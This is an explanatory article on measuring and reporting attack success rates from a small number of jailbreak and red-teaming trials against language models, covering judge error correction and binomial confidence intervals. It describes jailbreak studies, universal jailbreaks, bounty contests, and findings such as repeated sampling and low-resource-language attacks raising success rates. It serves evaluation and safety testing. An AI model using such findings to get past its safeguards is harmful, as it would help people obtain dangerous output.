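# Estimating and Reporting Attack Success from a Few Adversarial Trials

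## Adversarial trials and why a few of them can mislead

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, in *Red Teaming*, traces the name to military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending force. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers.

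People use the term "red teaming" loosely. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, objects that it now covers every kind of AI testing, when red teaming is only one phase of a longer process. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope of red teaming, its structure or the criteria for assessing it. In the narrower class of trials reported as percentages, an attacker tries to make a system do something its developer has forbidden, and someone records whether the attempt succeeded.

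### The basic terms

Most such trials target a model's safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop dangerous output even when someone deliberately tries to extract it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to start again each time.

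Definitions differ on how wide the range must be. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model and its tests, uses the word only for jailbreaks that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once.

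An attempt is one try by one attacker at one goal against one system, and it ends in success or failure. The goal is the specific forbidden thing the attacker wants. The judge decides whether the attempt succeeded, and can be a person, a simple program that searches the answer for certain words, or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress that the judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the standard the evaluator has in mind.

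A threat model states who the attacker is, what goals and access they have, how much effort they put in, and how many tries they get. Two tests of the same safeguards that differ only in their threat model can give very different results, for instance if only one lets the attacker take back a blocked move.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful, and an evaluator always has to state which. Someone who tries ten times at a single goal and succeeds once has a rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by goals. From the name, a reader would expect the share of attempts, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates reflect the share of goals.

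Whichever share it is, it describes only the attempts that took place, and evaluators nearly always want to know something more general. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the participants, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients who were never in the trial. The true rate that evaluators use the trials to estimate is called the target quantity, or estimand. A 95% interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true rate 95% of the time if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times. The interval accounts for chance variation, but not for a judge who miscounts or for attackers who do not resemble the ones people worry about.

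### Who attacks, and why trials are few

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within a few weeks nearly every kind of attacker had tested it. Anthropic ran its own automated attacker, hired outside vendors, and gave access to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff pose as attackers. It also ran a bounty contest with the security company Gray Swan that paid for successful jailbreaks. Uninvited attackers also took an interest. In the week of the release, the trade outlet SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was disputing an alleged jailbreak, and Anthropic later opened a channel for independent researchers to submit their findings.

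Contest entrants are often amateurs. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community around the platform grew to about 15,000 people, and the latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes.

Although many people are involved, data are limited because skilled time is scarce. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one of them and more than 7 hours in the other. Each figure comes from a single search. To learn how much the second figure varies from expert to expert, an evaluator who wanted ten such searches would need about 70 expert hours for one system and one category of misuse. Gray Swan's chief executive also told Kahn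 that the pool of people able and willing to attack the leading models has shrunk, because attacking systems that browse and act takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

The systems being tested also change. Within two days of Fable 5's release, Anthropic had changed how one group of its safeguards behaved. Twelve weeks after the release, it put out a successor with updated safeguards, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes. A developer who learns of a serious break will try to fix it, so often nobody can repeat the attempt that succeeded. AISI called its findings on Fable 5 interim results from a "compressed testing window", and it was still testing the model when it went public.

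Automation helps less than the raw number of attempts suggests. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, but a single toolkit generated them all, so they are closer to repeated attempts by one attacker than to attempts by many. FAR.AI also reports that real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some of the models.

### Showing that a break is possible, and measuring how often breaks happen

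People run these trials for two different purposes. One is to show that a break is possible, which takes only a single success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use as a kind of "existence proof". It yields examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for, and it needs no percentage. AISI's statement that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested is an existence proof of this kind. We can't tell from it how many of an ordinary attacker's attempts would succeed.

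One successful trial shows that a break is possible, but a run of failed trials doesn't rule one out. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two of the four models it tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that this did not certify them as safe, because they had withstood only the attacks it ran.

The other purpose is to measure how often breaks happen. This is much more demanding, because the evaluator must choose goals in advance, state the kind of attacker, apply one standard of success throughout, and record failures as carefully as successes. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives an example from Scale AI, a company that tests models. On 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, the leading model with openly downloadable weights produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%,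 and the two best stayed below 1%. The paper also recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts.

Even a carefully counted success rate applies only to the goals tested. The trade outlet SC Media reported that the same automated attacker from Anthropic succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and unrepresentative of real cyber work, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex, realistic tasks. The 5.4% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a serious cyber attack would get through.

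Trials run to find a break are a poor basis for estimating a success rate. The attacker drops whatever fails, continues with whatever nearly worked, and may stop at the first success, so it is hard to say what the number of successes divided by attempts estimates. Conversely, a very low success rate does not prove that the system cannot be broken.

### Four difficulties with a raw percentage

With ten attempts, one extra success changes the measured success rate by ten percentage points. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail on all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

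Attackers are also unequal, and their results varied widely in tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. By early June the public bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic put at roughly 1,000 hours of effort, or a little over half a minute per attempt. It produced two jailbreaks, neither of them universal, that each worked on a single task. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. AISI's team needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew answers to single cyberoffensive questions, and about two more days to extend it to multi-step tasks, with mixed results. These results are not directly comparable, because bounty entrants had to complete whole tasks and the public bounty ran on a different model with similar safeguards. Still, differences in skill and time must account for some of the gap. A success rate pooled over all participants changes with the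 mix of people, even if the system stays the same.

Results also vary because language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse an input on one run and answer the same input on the next. If one success is enough to count a goal as broken, the percentage of goals broken rises with the number of tries per goal, even though each try is no more likely to work.

The last difficulty is selective publication, meaning that successes and failures have different chances of becoming public. AISI had evaluated more than 30 models before publishing its first trends report but had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Gray Swan also runs private contests whose participants sign nondisclosure agreements, Kahn reports. But a hobbyist who fails rarely has a reason to announce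 it. A percentage calculated from public reports therefore omits unknown numbers of both successes and failures, and it can be too high or too low.

### An invented exercise with eight attackers

A made-up example combines these difficulties. Eight people, A to H, attack the same system, and each makes ten attempts at the same goal. The system does not change during the exercise, and the judge makes no mistakes. A succeeds five times, B succeeds once, and the other six never succeed.

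The eight attackers made 80 attempts and succeeded in 6, so the attack success rate is 7.5% of attempts. Two of the eight succeeded at least once, so the rate is 25% of attackers. There was only one goal and the attackers reached it, so the rate is 100% of goals. The statement "the system was broken" is also true, and would have been true after a single success.

All of these statements are correct, but they answer different questions, and readers who saw only one would form very different pictures depending on which one they saw. A developer deciding whether there is a hole to fix needs to know only that the system was broken. Someone asking how many people in a similar group would get through, given ten tries each, needs the figure of one quarter. The 7.5% is the chance that an attempt drawn at random from the 80 was a success. It matches no individual's success rate, since A succeeded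 half the time, B one time in ten, and the others never.

The two percentages are also sensitive to different changes. Without A, the exercise would have produced one success in 70 attempts, about 1.4%. If A had taken part but B's one successful attempt had failed, the share of successful attempts would have fallen only from 7.5% to 6.25%, but the share of successful attackers would have halved, from a quarter to an eighth. Selective publication could widen the range further, from five successes in ten attempts if only A reported results to none in sixty if only C to H did.

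## Deciding what counts as success and which rate to estimate

The eight-attacker exercise produced 7.5%, 25% and 100% because nobody had decided beforehand which rate to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft found the same problem when they reviewed published jailbreak research. Papers often defined the attack success rate ambiguously, and the code released with them often left out the calculation. The researchers want evaluators to define the target quantity precisely by deciding four things: what counts as success, which goals matter, what conditions the attacker works under, and how to combine separate attempts into one number. The first three decisions belong to the threat model.

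### Four decisions that fix the target quantity

A success criterion is a rule that sorts every possible response to a goal into success or failure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as the verdict of an ideal expert who applies the developer's policy without error. Even a judge who matched that expert could not make up for a badly chosen criterion. In their example, counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus" is precise but has nothing to do with safety. In practice, the differences between criteria are less obvious. An evaluator might count any response that isn't a refusal, only responses that break the developer's policy, or only those that would help someone do harm. Many responses meet the first criterion but not the last, because they avoid refusing without helping anyone.

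A test's success rate applies to a larger population of goals only if the tested goals resemble that population. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests succeeded without a jailbreak. This may be because some requests were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, rather than because the models were very unsafe. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that a model could not answer without clearly breaking OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had contrasted them with OpenAI's explicit ban on such uses. Those rates are weak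 evidence about how often the models violate the ban, because most of the requests did not clearly fall under it.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same problem. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests, so a higher rate for fraud than for hate speech may only mean that the fraud requests were easier. If the goals in each category were a fair sample of users' real requests, the comparison would at least describe how often the system misbehaves in use.

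The conditions of attack include the attacker's skill, effort and access, the system's settings, and how the attack was developed. An attacker may develop the attack on the system under test or on a different one, and may tune it on the same goals used to score it. An attack tuned and scored on the same fifty goals will usually score higher than it would on fifty new ones.

The number of attempts per goal and the rule for combining their results determine which rate the evaluator estimates. One attempt per goal estimates the one-attempt rate, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With K attempts per goal, evaluators usually count the goal as broken if any attempt succeeds, and so estimate the K-attempt rate.

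When several attacks are tried on several goals, the evaluator must also decide whether the attacker may use a different attack for each goal. Suppose each of ten attacks works on only one of ten goals, and no two work on the same goal. The success rate is 100% if the attacker may switch attacks between goals, but at most 10% if the attacker has to use one attack throughout. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper that used "Top-1" for the first kind of rate and another that used it for the second.

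### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify a comparison. The target quantities have to be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each observed rate has to be a valid measurement of its target. For example, if more patients survived two years on a new medical treatment than survived three years on the old one, that wouldn't show that the new treatment is better. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison fairer.

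They found this kind of mismatch in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared a new jailbreak method with an established one on Meta's chat model Llama 2 13B. The new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31. For the new method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response and counted the request as broken if that response passed. For the established method, they generated one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would yield at least one success in 392 responses about 98% of the time, so the extra responses alone could produce a large gap.

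Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the same 100 requests. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the model's output more random. They concluded that the settings raised the score only when each request was tried many times.

They also tested repeated requests with no jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had scored 17 jailbreak methods by whether any of about 50 tries worked, but had given each plain request in their baseline only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random output, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. Different judges scored the two sets of results,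 so the five-point gap means little. Still, repeating a plain request 50 times apparently achieves most of what the best jailbreak did. An evaluator who allows K tries per goal therefore needs a baseline that repeats each plain request K times.

Llama 2 is more than three years old, so these percentages are no guide to current systems. They illustrate a measurement mistake that an evaluator could make just as easily with a new model.

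### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's reliability. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine failures that the judge marks as successes. If both are the same for all responses, they determine the rate an evaluator should expect to observe:

expected observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

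Suppose attackers break a system on 2% of attempts, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would mark as successes about 18 of the 20 real successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The observed rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three quarters of the marked responses would be failures. Improvements to the system would also barely change the observed rate. If the developer halved the true rate to 1%, the observed rate would fall only to about 5.9%, and it would still be 5% if nobody could break the system.

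A judge whose errors differ between systems can make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems share a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its mistakes are mostly false positives on one system and mostly false negatives on the other, so the expected observed rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite results by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in which changing the judge reversed a ranking. Success rates were 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

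False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, consider a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes. With 50 responses per goal and independent errors, that judge would count about 39.5% of goals as broken even if every response was a failure. A judge that always misjudges the same kind of response would concentrate its errors on fewer goals.

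Too few evaluations report measured error rates for their judge. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked FAR.AI's automated judge against 600 responses that members of FAR.AI's red team had labelled by hand. The judge wrongly marked 8 of 354 failures as successes (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 genuine successes (23.6%), so its TPR was about 0.76. Its error rates varied by subject. It missed a third of the successes in biology but 11.4% in cyber attacks, and its false positive rate reached 7.6% for chemical threats.

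Even these figures do not transfer directly to other batches of responses. For the two models that broke most often, the team balanced its sample between responses that the judge had marked as successes and responses that it had not. If a judge marks only a few percent of responses, as may happen in ordinary testing, the successes among the many unmarked responses would make up more than 23.6% of all successes.

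### Correcting for the judge, and why to read the responses

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for large language model (LLM) judges and estimating the two error rates from responses whose true labels are known. In the example above, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) gives the true rate of 2%.

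With few trials the correction becomes erratic, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. In 50 attempts, the judge will mark three or four responses as successes on average. Three marks give a corrected rate of 1.2%, four give 3.5% and five give 5.9%. Two marks give minus 1.2%, which is impossible, and the judge will mark two or fewer about a third of the time. The evaluator can round a negative rate up to zero, but the next exercise of the same size might as easily give 6%.

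In practice the error rates are estimates too. If the FPR of 0.05 came from 5 mistakes in 100 hand-labelled failures, the real FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. An observed rate of 6.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 5% if the FPR is 2%, and to a negative rate if it is 11%. When the judge is poor, the gap between TPR and FPR is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can then widen sharply.

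Researchers outside red teaming have met these limits with real data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined models that are supposed to recommend only items from a given catalogue. For one catalogue, the correction depended on three labelled examples of items outside it, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled responses per condition and concluded that these were too few for a precise corrected figure. A larger labelled sample would narrow the interval, but the evaluator would still have to assume that the judge makes the same errors on the unlabelled responses.

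A judge that reports no successes is no more reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. With such a judge, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the false positive rate, and an observed rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate.

When trials are few, reading the responses is better than correcting the total. Reading every response that the judge marked as a success removes the false positives. In the example, this leaves 18 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 1.8%, which is close to the true rate. With 50 attempts, there would be only three or four marked responses to read, and the evaluator might as well read all 50 and find the missed successes too. The evaluator should read every claimed success before including it in a small count,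 because one false success in 50 attempts adds two percentage points to the rate.

Whoever grades a response has to read all of it, because the opening alone can make a successful attack look like a failure. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a random sample of responses that a panel of judge models had unanimously marked as successes. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, but most of these went on to supply what the attacker had asked for.

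Human readers make mistakes too. Timm and colleagues found 84 responses on which the automated judge and the human label disagreed, and had reviewers relabel them without seeing either verdict. The reviewers overturned the original human label on 18 of them. Nobody reread the other 516 responses, so any mistakes the judge and human shared are still in the published error rates.

### One procedure, four success rates

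In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the measured success rate can vary with the judge. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, and counted a request as broken if at least one of the 100 responses succeeded. A judge that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 100%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%, Qwen3, a language model following written scoring instructions, gave 50%, and manual review gave about 42%.

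The 100% means only that every request drew at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The 42% from the hand reading relied on one author's informal sense of what counts as success, so it isn't a gold standard either. But it is much closer to the 50% than to the other rates, and the hand reading mostly agreed with the successes Qwen3 had marked.

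The same judges also produced different rankings of the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three models, with 150 cases of each kind. Attacks that used less widely spoken languages had the highest success rate of the eight under the refusal-phrase judge (96.0%) and the lowest under Qwen3 (2.7%). In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers read, the model had merely translated the request back into English. For another kind of attack, the classifier counted no successes and Qwen3 counted 56, so the classifier was not consistently the more lenient judge.

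Judges may disagree because they make different mistakes or because they apply different criteria, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independently labelled responses to distinguish between these explanations. They tested small models on 50 requests and did not repeat the whole experiment, so differences of a few points should be ignored, but a gap of 93 points is too large to dismiss for these reasons. That gap also casts some doubt on the comparison of 83% with 88% on Llama 2 7B, where Chouldechova and colleagues had expected the two judges to mostly agree.

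### Hundreds of successes and no universal jailbreak

Franco (2026) counted 620 successful attempts against Claude Fable 5. Timm and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 different attacks against the same model and found no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible despite appearing contradictory, and the four decisions that define a target quantity explain how.

Franco ran automated attacks on 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm. A scoring model picked out apparent successes as the attacks ran, and five judge models then reviewed them. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of the five judges found the response harmful, which gave 620 successes for Fable 5 and 1,315 for Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier version of the study used a majority vote of three judges and counted 702 and 1,620. One of those three found 99% to 100% of the responses it reviewed harmful, so a response nearly always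 needed only one vote from the other two.

Franco also recalculated the rates under stricter and looser voting rules, for the two kinds of attack that all three models in the revised study had faced in full:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
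| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but its rate varies more than fivefold across the rules. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap ranks as the rule gets stricter. The comparison between those two is also confounded, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model than the one used against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

The choice of denominator matters as much as the voting rule. Across all four kinds of attack, 620 of about 66,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.9%. Nearly 47,000 of those attempts used one weak kind of attack, which Franco applied in six versions to every goal. With the strongest kind alone, the rate against Fable 5 was 5.0%.

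Fable 5 also returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts summarized in the table. Among non-empty responses, the strongest kind of attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, so the two models look almost equally easy to break when they reply. But an attacker who gets an empty response has still failed, so the 5.0% rate, which counts those responses as failures, is the better estimate of an attacker's chances.

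Franco describes these rates as lower bounds because the judges never saw the successes that the scoring model had missed. This holds only if the judges counted few failures as successes, and nobody has checked this by hand on a large sample.

Timm and colleagues used a far stricter combining rule. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of the goals in a domain (54 of 72), and it first had to pass two smaller screens. An attack that worked on three of the eight goals in the first screen was dropped and not counted. Franco's most productive attacks instead rewrote the prompt for each goal, so hundreds of successes could come from hundreds of prompts that each worked once.

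The two studies would probably have disagreed even with a shared definition of success, because their goals and conditions also differed. All 360 goals in the FAR.AI study by Timm and colleagues concerned cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. Franco's goals ranged from malware to insults and bad medical advice. Only six of his 620 successes against Fable 5 were in cybersecurity, while close to 30% were in a category covering bias, harassment and hate speech. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the system's replies, which produced about 90% of Franco's successes.

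Neither count measures how much damage a success could do. Anthropic has proposed a way to grade that in a draft severity framework. For a company whose public chatbot must not produce abuse, Franco's 620 is the more relevant result. The FAR.AI study is more relevant to someone worried about a single reusable method for extracting weapons knowledge, although its attackers never adjusted to Fable 5's replies.

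## Putting an uncertainty interval on a few trials

After an evaluator has chosen which rate to estimate and read the responses to check the judge, the measured rate can still be off by chance. An attacker who succeeds on three of five attempts may have a true success rate of 60%, but 30% and 85% are also plausible. The simplest way to find the range of plausible rates is to assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Real attackers violate both assumptions, and later sections relax them.

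### The binomial model

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chances of independent events multiply, so an attacker who succeeds twice, fails, succeeds again and fails again does so with probability p × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p), or p³(1 − p)². Every other order of three successes and two failures has the same probability, and there are ten such orders. The probability of three successes in five attempts is therefore 10p³(1 − p)². For x successes in n attempts, the formula is

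P(x) = [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where the fraction in front counts the possible orders. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution.

If the true rate is 60%, an attacker will succeed on exactly three of five attempts about 35% of the time. That probability is 13% if the true rate is 30%, and 7% if it is 90%. If the true rate is 10%, the probability is only 0.8%, so a rate that low is hard to believe after seeing three successes in five. An interval contains the rates that are still believable given the results, and the methods for computing one differ mainly in where they set the cutoff.

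### Why the textbook interval fails

Introductory courses teach a shortcut. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the result of one attempt has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent attempts has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, a measure of how far the observed share typically falls from the true rate. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Nobody knows p, so the textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, uses the observed share s in its place:

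s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 0 successes in 10 attempts, s is 0 and so is the standard error. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove no attempt could ever succeed. With 3 successes in 5 attempts, the interval runs from 17% to 103%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Zero-width intervals are common when attacks rarely work. If the true success rate is 5%, all ten attempts fail about 60% of the time, which produces a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The interval's coverage, meaning the share of repetitions in which it contains the true rate, is therefore about 40% instead of the intended 95%.

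Extra attempts don't reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact coverage for many combinations of true rate and sample size and found that it rises and falls irregularly. With a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% for 17 attempts, 90.4% for 18 and 91.9% for 40. With a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 attempts and drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop happens because successes come in whole numbers. The interval for exactly one success, which occurs about 15% of the time, just reaches 0.5% at 591 attempts and just falls short at 592.

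Many textbooks add a rule for when the interval is safe to use, such as expecting at least five successes and five failures. Brown and colleagues looked at the rules in 11 popular texts and found them unreliable. With 40 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the evaluator should expect about 20 of each, which easily satisfies the rule, yet coverage is the 91.9% given above.

### Three better intervals

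The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids plugging the observed share into the standard error. It tests each candidate rate p with the standard error that p itself implies, and keeps p if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with z = 1.96,

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z / (n + z²)] × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

Since z² is nearly 4, the centre of the interval is close to the success rate the evaluator would get after adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. For 3 successes in 5 trials, the centre is 55.7% and the half-width is 32.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 23% to 88%.

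The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average across possible true rates, but it can be lower for particular rates, especially very low ones, which matter for well-defended systems. After one success in 50 attempts, its lower limit is just above 0.35%. If the true rate is 0.35%, any success in 50 attempts produces an interval that misses it, and that happens about 16% of the time. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower limit after a single success with 0.051/n, which is 0.1% in this case.

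The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every true rate and any number of attempts, as long as the binomial model holds. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 3 of 5, these limits are about 15% and 95%. Software finds them from the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

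lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

When x is 0 the lower limit is 0, and when x is n the upper limit is 1. The guarantee makes the interval wider. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't strictly need that guarantee.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the trials. A Beta(a, b) prior is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying it by the binomial probability of x successes in n trials adds the exponents, so the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior therefore acts like a successes and b failures from earlier trials. The 95% Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5% point of the posterior to its 97.5% point.

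If the prior and the model are right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside a 95% Bayesian credible interval. For Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, the 95% refers to how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many repetitions, though people often read them the Bayesian way. A common default prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), whose intervals also have coverage close to 95% in most cases. By convention, the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval is set to 0 when there are no successes.

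| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys (Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 21.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 17.1% to 102.9% | 23.1% to 88.2% | 14.7% to 94.7% | 20.9% to 90.6% |
| 6 of 80 | 1.7% to 13.3% | 3.5% to 15.4% | 2.8% to 15.6% | 3.2% to 14.8% |

Wilson is a good default for reporting a measured rate. Clopper–Pearson is better when someone will rely on the limit itself, such as a developer claiming that the rate is below some threshold. A Bayesian interval makes sense when the evaluator has real evidence from before the trials or needs a full distribution for a further calculation. By 80 attempts the three mostly agree, so the choice matters much less than at 5 or 10.

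The last row comes from the invented exercise with eight attackers. One person had five of the six successes, and attempts by the same person resemble each other, so all three intervals are too narrow for estimating how often new attackers would succeed.

### What simulations found

Evaluators of language models often use the textbook interval or a close variant. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept such methods, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but argue against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred. They found that these methods usually underestimate uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised benchmarks, and they recommend Bayesian and other alternatives.

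Two simulation studies from 2026 support them on the main point. In a simulation the researcher chooses the true rate, generates many artificial experiments and counts how often each interval contains that rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, samples of up to 100, and 2,000 artificial experiments for each combination:

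| Method | Coverage at n = 15 | Coverage, all sizes | Worst combination | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The Wilson interval is less than three points wider than the textbook interval on average, a small increase for the improvement in coverage. Even with 100 attempts, the textbook interval covered the true rate only 91.3% of the time. Artificial data might exaggerate the problem, so Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks. With 15 examples, the textbook interval covered the full benchmark's rate 84.9% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%.

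*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested intervals on samples of 10 to 250 with true rates from 50% to 95%. The paper studies how often programs classify text correctly, but a 95% success rate poses the same statistical problem as a 5% one with successes and failures swapped. At the higher rates and with fewer than 50 examples, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals did far better. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which applies the textbook formula after adding roughly two successes and two failures. It is easier to calculate by hand than the Wilson interval and never narrower.

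Both studies also warn against the basic bootstrap, which redraws samples from the observed results and measures how much the share varies between them. If all ten attempts failed, every redrawn sample contains ten failures, so the bootstrap gives a zero-width interval, as the textbook formula does. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage at 15 attempts was 69.4%.

Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the Bayesian method they propose for comparing two systems on the same questions. In Arawjo's simulations, an older non-Bayesian interval had better worst-case coverage (91.7% against 89.0%) and ran much faster. The disagreement is about which replacement to use, so it doesn't support the textbook interval.

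Arawjo's software does not print statistics for fewer than 15 examples. That is sensible for a capability test, where more questions are easy to add. But an evaluator with five expert attempts may have no way to get ten more, and the Clopper–Pearson guarantee still holds at five. An interval from 15% to 95% at least shows readers how uncertain the attack success rate remains after five attempts.

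### When every attempt fails

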